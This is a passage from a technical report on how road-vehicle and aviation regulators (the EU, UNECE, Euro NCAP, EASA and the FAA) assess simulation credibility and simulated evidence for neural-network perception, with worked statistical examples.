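| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the planned tests? | If the ODD includes dusk, do the comparisons with real images include dusk? |

The manufacturer first determines how critical each model and program in its simulation toolchain is. This depends on how badly people could be hurt if the tool caused an error in the finished vehicle, and how strongly its results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. A camera model that supplies the evidence for pedestrian detection would need a full assessment.

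The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain that produced data for the approval, and be able to trace each result to the toolchain version and set-up that produced it. It must describe the real data it used to check the models, the quality of those data, and how it calibrated the models. It must explain why it trusts the skills of the people who validate and use the simulation, and the authority may not substitute its own judgement of their expertise for the manufacturer's.

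The next step is verification, which checks that the programs correctly solve the equations they contain. The manufacturer looks for flaws in the code and estimates numerical errors, such as those from a time step that is too long. It then changes the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most. If raising the sun by two degrees changes the network's detection distance for a pedestrian by 8 m, the manufacturer has to model the sun's position carefully.

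Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer lists the scenarios it uses for this comparison and the limits of their parameters. The scenarios must cover as much of the ODD as possible, and there must be enough of them to expect the toolchain to perform the same way in unlisted scenarios. This last requirement is hard to meet for rendered images, because a camera model that is accurate at noon may be inaccurate at dusk.

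Under the regulation, the manufacturer validates "one or more" of the following, depending on the toolchain's purpose: single models (such as the camera), the vehicle with its environment, the sensors with their environment, or the whole system. Validating only the vehicle's motion could therefore be enough for a test of braking distances, but it would provide no evidence about perception.

### Tolerance, random variation and uncertainty

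The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how closely simulated and real results must agree, but the manufacturer has to justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. For example, if the simulated car starts braking from 50 km/h 0.1 s earlier than the real one, it stops 1.4 m shorter. This difference hardly matters if the simulated car stops 6 m before a pedestrian, but if it stops only 1 m before, the real car might not stop in time.

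The manufacturer sets the tolerance when it analyses the simulation's purpose and limits, and must then show during validation that the results meet it. The order matters because a manufacturer that chose the tolerance after seeing the results could make any simulator pass.

For models with random elements, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers, the manufacturer must also state the variance of the results, which measures how widely they scatter, and it must be possible to repeat a run exactly so that an authority can examine a particular failure. The variance helps the authority judge how far to trust a single run, but variance alone can hide a rare collision. If a car stays about 3 m from a pedestrian in 999 runs and hits the pedestrian in one, the standard deviation is only about 10 cm.

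In the last step, the uncertainty analysis, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the input data, the model parameters and the model structure. It can estimate the structural uncertainty by comparing different modelling approaches, such as two ways of rendering rain. The manufacturer then calculates how these uncertainties together affect the result, and adds a safety margin if necessary.

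For example, suppose a simulated car stops 2.0 m before a pedestrian. The distance at which the network first detects the pedestrian is uncertain by 1.5 m and the braking distance by 0.8 m. If the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is

$$
\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.7\ \text{m}
$$

The car still has 0.3 m to spare. If comparing two rendering methods adds another 1.4 m, the total rises to 2.2 m, and the simulated stop is no longer good evidence that the real car would stop in time.

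The manufacturer must also distinguish, as far as it can, between random variation, which it can only measure, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which it can reduce. For example, more photographs of wet roads would reduce uncertainty about how rain affects the network, but would not reduce the random variation in how other drivers behave.

The manufacturer must record all of this in a simulation handbook and keep it up to date for as long as the simulation is in use.

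The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left Part 4 unchanged. In Annex III, it replaced only a figure on distances at junctions and a paragraph on safety management by suppliers and other partners. It also added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards letting manufacturers sell vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers. The small-series scheme that has let other fully automated vehicles onto the market since 2022 allows only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year.

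### What the authority tests itself

The authority must assess the manufacturer's documents on the simulation. It may also carry out physical tests to check the complete toolchain.

Physical tests of the vehicle, by contrast, are compulsory. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them, leaving out scenarios that are not part of the vehicle's ODD:

- On a test track, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, change lanes, follow another vehicle and respond to cut-ins. It also has to avoid obstacles, including a stationary one that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. It must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object such as a manhole lid.
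- On the road, it has to deal with junctions, roundabouts, traffic signs, roadworks and parking spaces.
- Further tests cover driving inside a car park, motorway entries, exits and toll stations, and the switch between manual and automated driving.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position, road curvature and other parameters, so the manufacturer cannot prepare the vehicle for a few known cases. Dummies and other substitutes for real road users must have the characteristics relevant to the sensors, so a dummy used to test a camera network must look enough like a pedestrian.

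These tests use the real camera and the real network, so they can reveal perception errors that the simulator missed. But they cover only a small part of the ODD. Even if the authority tested 60 randomly chosen conditions and the vehicle passed every time, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the $3/n$ rule. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the vehicle is safe in the conditions the authority did not test, and simulated evidence matters most for those conditions.

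Once the vehicle is on the market, the manufacturer must also report serious collisions without delay and send the authority a yearly report on safety in service. The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what was assessed before the launch. For example, if simulations predicted one emergency stop per 10,000 km and the vehicles recorded five, the manufacturer would have to find out why the simulations were wrong. For a rare failure, such a discrepancy may appear only after an accident.

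The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, publishes interpretation documents to help authorities apply the rules consistently. The second addendum, JRC (2025), covers the authority's own tests and the ODD.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that the two sets have the same technical basis but different legal effects. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and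 China, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it. The United States, China and the EU all voted for the template, according to the session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In June, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

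Both sets of rules require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, made up of claims, supporting arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians at dusk. The evidence could include thousands of simulated crossings, some repeated on a test track, and recordings from public roads to show that the simulated pedestrians behave realistically. Overall, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.

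Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests, and their test environments must meet credibility criteria. The text that countries voted for also requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each simulation toolchain, a requirement that UNECE experts proposed shortly before the vote. For example, a manufacturer whose simulator can't reproduce glare would have to document that limit.

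According to a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, supported the template but criticised this approach in its comments on the draft. It called the requirements for simulation credibility "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the draft gave manufacturers no clear benchmark for when validation is sufficient.

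The two complaints are compatible, and both also apply to the European Commission's Part 4. A manufacturer can follow every step and document every skill without knowing whether the authority will accept its simulator. But a fixed benchmark would have to suit both a parking system at walking pace and a truck on a motorway. The association recommends requirements that depend on the risk, but someone would still have to decide how much validation each risk requires.

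The authority can check the safety case with confirmatory tests. According to a proposal UNECE published to explain this part of the regulation, the choice of scenarios depends on the system, its ODD and the safety case. Tests may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They may also be virtual, as long as they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. A virtual test with the manufacturer's own toolchain can reveal a scenario the manufacturer overlooked. But it would repeat any error in the simulated images, so an authority needs tests with a real camera to check claims about perception.

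UNECE experts are still working on guidance for applying both sets of rules. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers simulation credibility and confirmatory tests, among other topics. The experts planned to present a revised version at a meeting in mid-September 2026.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so there is no type-approval process in which an authority could examine a simulator. According to Inside Global Tech, there was also no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026.

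The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, asked for public comments on the UN template in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a vote in favour, each country that has signed the underlying agreement should start the process of adopting all or part of the template. A country that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The US vote in June therefore does not make the credibility criteria binding on American manufacturers.

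The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply. A tolerance that each manufacturer justifies to an assessor would be hard to turn into such a standard.

### Simulated images as evidence about perception

Part 4 of the European Commission's regulation sets no numerical threshold for the realism of a simulated sensor. It does not specify how similar a rendered image must be to a photograph, or how closely a network's outputs on the two must agree. The manufacturer must still address perception errors. The regulation lists missed and false detections as hazards, and gives low sun that dazzles cameras as an example of a critical scenario.

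Suppose a manufacturer wants to use rendered images as evidence that its camera network detects crossing pedestrians in time. Applied to this case, the rules would lead to roughly the following work:

1. State the scope, including the camera model, its position on the car, and the range of light and weather.
2. Take photographs with the real camera throughout this range, measure where the pedestrians were, and render the same scenes.
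3. Run the network on both sets of images and compare its outputs.
4. Repeat some complete runs on a test track and compare when the car starts to brake and where it stops.
5. Include the differences in the uncertainty analysis and add a safety margin.

For step 3, the regulation mentions the detection rate as a possible measure. Suppose the network detects about 95% of pedestrians, and the manufacturer wants to know the difference between the two rates to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the two sets of images are independent, each needs about

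$$
n \approx 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 910
$$

images, and this number applies to each condition the manufacturer wants to check separately, such as dusk or rain. Successive frames from one drive do not count as independent images. Using matched scenes can reduce the number, because the same pedestrians are then easy or hard to see in both sets.

Equal detection rates in simulation and reality are still not enough, because the length of each run of misses also affects safety. At ten images per second, a network that misses 5% of frames might miss isolated frames, or ten in a row every 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m during ten missed frames. If the misses are scattered in simulation but consecutive in reality, the detection rates match but the simulated car is much safer than the real one. The manufacturer should also compare how long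 the misses last, and confirm the effect in step 4.

Many choices still require judgement, including the tolerance, the number of photographs, the conditions to compare and the measure. One manufacturer could propose a tolerance of 1 percentage point and another 5, and an authority could accept both if it found the reasons convincing. A fixed limit on image similarity would make decisions more uniform, but it would be a poor substitute for comparing the network's outputs, because two images with the same pixel error can affect a network very differently.

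The regulation also allows manufacturers to reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. This saves work when only the controller has changed, but a manufacturer that has retrained the network would have good reason to repeat at least step 3.

### Euro NCAP and perfect perception

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings to help buyers compare new cars, also accepts simulated results, but under rules that exclude perception. Its ratings are separate from type approval. Its protocol *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), introduced in January 2026, allows manufacturers to assume "perfect perception" in their simulations. The simulation then treats every object in a sensor's idealised field of view as certain to exist, and the object appears as soon as the physical sensors would have classified it.

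The simulations predict how emergency braking and lane assistance perform over a grid of test cases, such as different car speeds and impact points. The process is as follows:

1. The manufacturer compares its simulation with its own physical tests.
2. It simulates the grid and submits its predictions.
3. Euro NCAP randomly selects some cases and tests them with a real car.
4. It compares the simulated and real results. In each group of scenarios, at least 75% of the selected cases must agree, or it rejects the simulations for that group.

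Unlike the European Commission, Euro NCAP does set numerical tolerances, though it still marks them as provisional.

| Scenario group | Time to collision when braking starts | Time to collision at the warning | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s |
| Turning | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m/s |
| Crossing | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | ±1.0 m/s |

A second measure, the ISO score, rates how well the simulated and real deceleration curves match, and must reach 0.5. Before calculating it, Euro NCAP shifts the curves so that braking starts at the same moment in both. If the real network recognises a pedestrian half a second late, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 m before it brakes, but the shifted curves could still match well. The tolerances in the table would catch this delay, but they apply only to the standard range of test cases. In the extended range, Euro NCAP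 uses the ISO score alone.

The simulated results therefore provide no evidence about the neural estimator. For example, when ground truth replaced TaxiNet's estimates, the system passed every run it had failed, so a simulation with perfect perception would have missed those failures.

The physical tests include real perception, but there are few of them and the 75% rule tolerates some disagreement. Suppose Euro NCAP tests eight cases in a group, so that two may disagree. If a perception problem made the real car differ from the simulation in 10% of all cases, the simulations would still have a 96% chance of passing the check. Perfect perception is a reasonable simplification for predicting how braking changes with speed when the target is easy to see, but it is unsuitable for finding out whether the camera network detects the target.

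## What aviation authorities require of evidence for learned perception

Aircraft equipment needs approval before it enters service. For software, much of the evidence is documentation that traces each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and a neural estimator has no such documentation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is therefore writing new rules for learned components, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is considering a different kind of safety argument. Both approaches allow for simulated evidence, whose value depends on how well the data match the conditions in service.

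### Why software certification does not fit a trained network

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them, and they record the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. In the taxiing system, an inspector could start from the line of code that multiplies the crosstrack estimate by −0.74 and find the requirement behind it, or start from the requirement and find the line and its tests.

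This does not work for the network that produces the estimate. Even the small taxiing network, which takes 8-by-16-pixel images, contains about 2,300 learned numbers, and no single number has the job of measuring the heading. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a network's "source code" is its training process and its weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes an earlier EASA study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

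The paper also argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that a trained network violates this assumption. This part of the argument is weaker, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can work out from the requirements what the network will output for an untested image.

Tests of the code don't help much either. DO-178C requires tests that exercise every part of the code, but a network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a test with a single photograph of a runway can cover almost every line.

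Engineers cannot avoid the problem by writing conventional perception software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name perception in poor visibility as a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. For example, nobody knows how to specify, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in haze.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

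The training data partly replace the detailed requirements, so the data and the training need their own checks. EASA calls these checks learning assurance, a term from its joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops visual landing guidance. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* describes the study as the source of the first proposed guidelines for machine learning in aircraft.

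Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second, smaller V in the middle for the data and the training, which turns the drawing into a W. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Define the system's requirements and the ODD of the learned component.
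2. Collect and label the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train the network.
4. Verify the trained network on test data that it has not seen.
5. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
6. Check independently that the data and the learning process met their requirements.
7. Test the complete system.

Simulation can enter at three points.

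| Point of entry | What simulation supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (step 2) | Labelled images of rare or dangerous positions | Whether the network learns features that only the simulator draws |
| Verification of the network (steps 4 and 5) | Test images for any chosen combination of conditions | Whether the network makes the same errors on real images |
| Tests of the system (step 7) | Closed-loop runs, including departures from the runway | Whether the scene, camera and aircraft models are accurate |

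Only the last of these is a closed-loop test, so steps 4 and 5 cannot show whether the network's errors would take the aircraft off the runway.

EASA set out its objectives for learning assurance in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project. Its use cases include Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. EASA has applied the guidelines to such use cases only in part, as demonstrations, so their inclusion does not mean EASA has approved either system.

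### Representative and complete data

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) summarises what EASA expects of the data. Developers have to:

- write down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including their completeness, representativeness and origin (objective DA-04);
- show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for example with a statistical goodness-of-fit test (anticipated means of compliance DM-07-2);
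- confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD (objective DM-08).

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a dataset differs from the prescribed distribution by more than chance would explain. Suppose it rains during 5% of landings and a dataset contains 10,000 independently chosen images. About 500 should show rain, with a standard deviation of 22. A dataset with 510 rainy images would pass, and one with 600 would fail.

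The TaxiNet test program of Fremont and colleagues was good for finding faults, but it put rain in a third of its scenes and would fail badly at such an airport.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* applies the test to generated simulation data, one parameter at a time. This is practical, but it can miss gaps in combinations of parameters. For example, if half of the prescribed landings are in the morning and half are on a wet runway, a set of 5,000 morning landings on a dry runway and 5,000 afternoon landings on a wet runway matches both figures but includes no morning landings on a wet runway.

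The test has a second limit for camera systems. A simulator draws its scenes from the distribution that engineers specify, so the scene parameters will match that distribution almost automatically. The test confirms that the program sampled correctly, but it does not examine the pixels, so X-Plane images without shadows could pass as easily as realistic ones.

Completeness is harder to show than representativeness. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the parameter space into small blocks, called hypercubes, and check how much data each contains and how stable the network is there. Dividing each of six parameters into ten intervals gives a million blocks. A set of 110,000 images, about as many as the synthetic part of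 LARD 2.0, would leave at least 89% of those blocks empty. Ten parameters would give ten billion blocks.

Simulation has an advantage here because engineers can render an image for any empty block, whereas they could not have a pilot land in every one. But a filled block is not necessarily safe, because a single image could miss a trouble spot as small as TaxiNet's runway crossing.

### Performance on images nobody has tested

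Representative test data let engineers estimate how well a network will perform on new images, which researchers call its generalisation. A conference paper by EASA (2026) on its approach to AI suggests that authorities ask applicants how they verified generalisation.

For a landing guidance network, engineers could define an error as a runway position that is wrong by more than a fixed amount. Let $\hat r$ be the share of errors on $n$ test images and $r$ the unknown share on all images from the same distribution. If the images are independent and played no part in training, a standard inequality states that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

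$$
|r - \hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points. The inequality needs no assumption about how the network works, so it suits a component that nobody can trace line by line. But it is far too loose for rare errors. To reduce the difference to one in 10,000, engineers would need about 184 million images. If the test produces no errors, the $3/n$ rule gives the same limit with 30,000 images.

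The number of independent images is usually much smaller than the number of files. Suppose a flight test records 20 one-minute approaches at ten images per second, for a total of 12,000 images. If the images were independent and the network made no errors, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.025% per image. However, the images from one approach share the same runway, sun and weather. If engineers count approaches instead, 20 successes are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 14% per approach.

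A simulator could add thousands of approaches in different light and make the bound much tighter, but the tighter bound would apply to the simulator's images. The flight test's looser bound applies to the camera's images, so engineers can't simply pool the two sets of approaches.

### Rules and standards still in preparation

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* base the work on the 2024 concept paper, so the paper's data objectives are a reasonable guide to what the final rules may require.

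The terms of reference separate the general framework, covered by NPA 2025-07, from its adaptation to individual fields, such as the approval of aircraft designs. A second proposal is to cover that adaptation, but it had not appeared by 10 September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that day that the comment period on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

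The first proposal applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A taxiing system supervised by a pilot would probably qualify, but one that taxis an aircraft with nobody on board would count as advanced automation, which EASA calls Level 3. EASA (2026) first covered Level 3 in a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which was open for comments until 12 August.

EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference gives the clearest short account of the evidence the agency wants. Applicants should show how they selected and labelled their data and why the data are representative. Their validation evidence should cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions and link clearly to the safety assessment. The paper does not mention simulation, so it has no separate procedure for it like the credibility assessment in the EU's road vehicle rules. An applicant who relied on rendered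 images would therefore have to provide the same evidence for them.

Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE formed in 2019. The standard is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what such a standard would need to contain. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

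Publication of the standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave a target of June 2026. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report that June, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives a new target of December 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish a report with supporting information in June 2027.

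### The runway alignment case

The FAA sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which takes another approach but does not represent FAA policy. The report builds a safety argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. DAL A is the strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

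The system resembles three copies of TaxiNet. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, an input filter rejects unusual images, and a neural network uses the remaining images to estimate crosstrack position and heading. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues use a small example network trained on public X-Plane images from Stanford, which show a Cessna 208B on a single runway. The network has versions for individual light conditions and one for all of them. The table gives the mean squared error, summed over the two outputs.

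| Trained on | Tested on morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Of the networks, the one trained on all conditions has the lowest error at night, but that error is still four to six times as large as its error by day. Its average error is 6.4 because the test set contains about equal numbers of images from each condition. If only 5% of landings were at night, the average would be 3.9.

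The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not fit. A product has to possess three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what the users want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
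- **Innocuity:** any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers cannot trace a group of weights to the requirement it serves. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers list the failure conditions, meaning everything the network could do that might endanger the aircraft, and address each one with a requirement on either the network component or the equipment that receives its output.

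Two of their requirements show how this works. The training data must include all known harmless variations that could affect the output, to guard against sensitivity to small changes in the image. Because a perception unit cannot detect when its estimate from an ordinary image is wrong, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

Paul and colleagues present both requirements only as illustrations, and both have gaps. The first covers known variations, but nobody had listed the aircraft's shadow as a problem for TaxiNet before the simulations exposed it. The second works only if the units make different mistakes. If two give the same wrong answer and the third is right, there may be no alarm because the three do not all disagree.

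If each of the three units is wrong at one moment in a thousand and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together at one moment in a billion. If a tenth of each unit's errors instead come from causes that affect all three, such as a runway crossing that hides the centreline, they will be wrong together at one moment in 10,000, or 100,000 times as often. Three networks trained on the same simulator's images could easily share such weaknesses.

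The ten-cycle delay also needs closed-loop testing. An aircraft rolling at 50 m/s and pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline moves 2.6 m sideways in a second. The alarm therefore comes after about 2.6 m of sideways movement at ten estimates per second, and after 26 m at one image per second, the rate at which Stanford recorded the data. If no pilot is on board, the alarm alone does not bring the aircraft back to the centreline.

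The input filter involves a similar conflict. It has to block images unlike the training data, but a network gives no estimate when its image is blocked, and the hazard assessment rates the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic too. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet rejected 18% of images. If three filters each rejected 18% independently, the aircraft would have no estimate 0.6% of the time, and more often if low sun dazzled all three cameras.

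### What the argument assumes

The argument for the network rests on several assumptions about the rest of the system and the development process:

- The camera units prepare images in exactly the same way during development, qualification and flight.
- The flight management system meets the requirements placed on it. Other engineers verify this separately, with the usual standards.
- Everyone involved agrees on the foreseeable operating conditions in enough detail to write requirements for the data.
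- The developers never see the data used for the final qualification, and the people who qualify the network do not use the development data.

The first assumption matters because the example network receives heavily processed images. The program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, averages the brightest pixels in each of 128 squares, and shifts the overall brightness to a fixed value. A small difference in any of these steps would change the network's input.

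Separating the data is sound, but it does not remove the reality gap. If both sets came from X-Plane, they could be independent and still have the same runway texture and lack the same glare. Paul and colleagues require both sets to be statistically related to the operating conditions, and leave engineers to show that they are.

They also acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to estimate a network's failure probability the way engineers do for an ordinary sensor, how to test efficiently whether data are representative in complex conditions, or how to detect failures reliably in flight. Their report is therefore a plan for an argument, without the evidence that would complete it for the example system.

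### Why a pilot training simulator is not enough

Airlines train pilots in simulators that authorities have inspected and qualified, but this qualification does not establish that a simulator is suitable for testing a neural estimator. Under the FAA's Part 60 rules and EASA's corresponding specifications, the operator compares the simulator's motion and handling with data from the real aircraft. Tests of the visual system check properties such as the field of view, brightness, contrast and resolution of the picture in front of the pilot.

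These tests help show that a pilot can learn to fly the aircraft in the simulator. The handling data could be useful for a closed-loop test because they support the dynamics model. But the simulator's image is meant for a person in the cockpit. TaxiNet's camera is on the wing and has its own lens, exposure and noise, and the network may react to details that a pilot ignores.

For example, a simulator might repeat the same patch of asphalt every 50 m. A pilot who noticed would still see a runway, but a network trained on the pattern might use it as a cue and fail on real asphalt. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on X-Plane images, and it did poorly on every other image source, which suggests this risk is real. Engineers would therefore need to separately compare the network's outputs on real and rendered images before using results from a qualified training simulator as evidence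 about perception.

### How much credit simulation should earn

Researchers and companies give simulation different roles. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* accepts that EASA's data objectives can be applied to generated data if the data match the prescribed distributions. Paul and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Durling and colleagues that went further and investigated whether adaptive stress testing could provide certification evidence for aircraft software. Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft developer, says its simulator saves flight time but does not replace flight tests.

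The disagreement arises partly because the claims being tested differ. A search can find a fault in the flight management system's voting logic without realistic images of asphalt. But a claim that the network recognises a wet runway at dusk needs realistic images as evidence, and matching the distribution of scenario parameters is not enough.

EASA's conference paper gives a principle for AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work, and this principle could help settle how much checking a simulator needs. A tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

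This seems to apply directly to simulators that use a neural network to draw the camera image. A manufacturer that counted 10,000 successful simulated landings towards its safety target would rely on the images being right in every landing, whereas one that used the simulator only to find suspicious cases, and then tested each of them in a real flight, would not.
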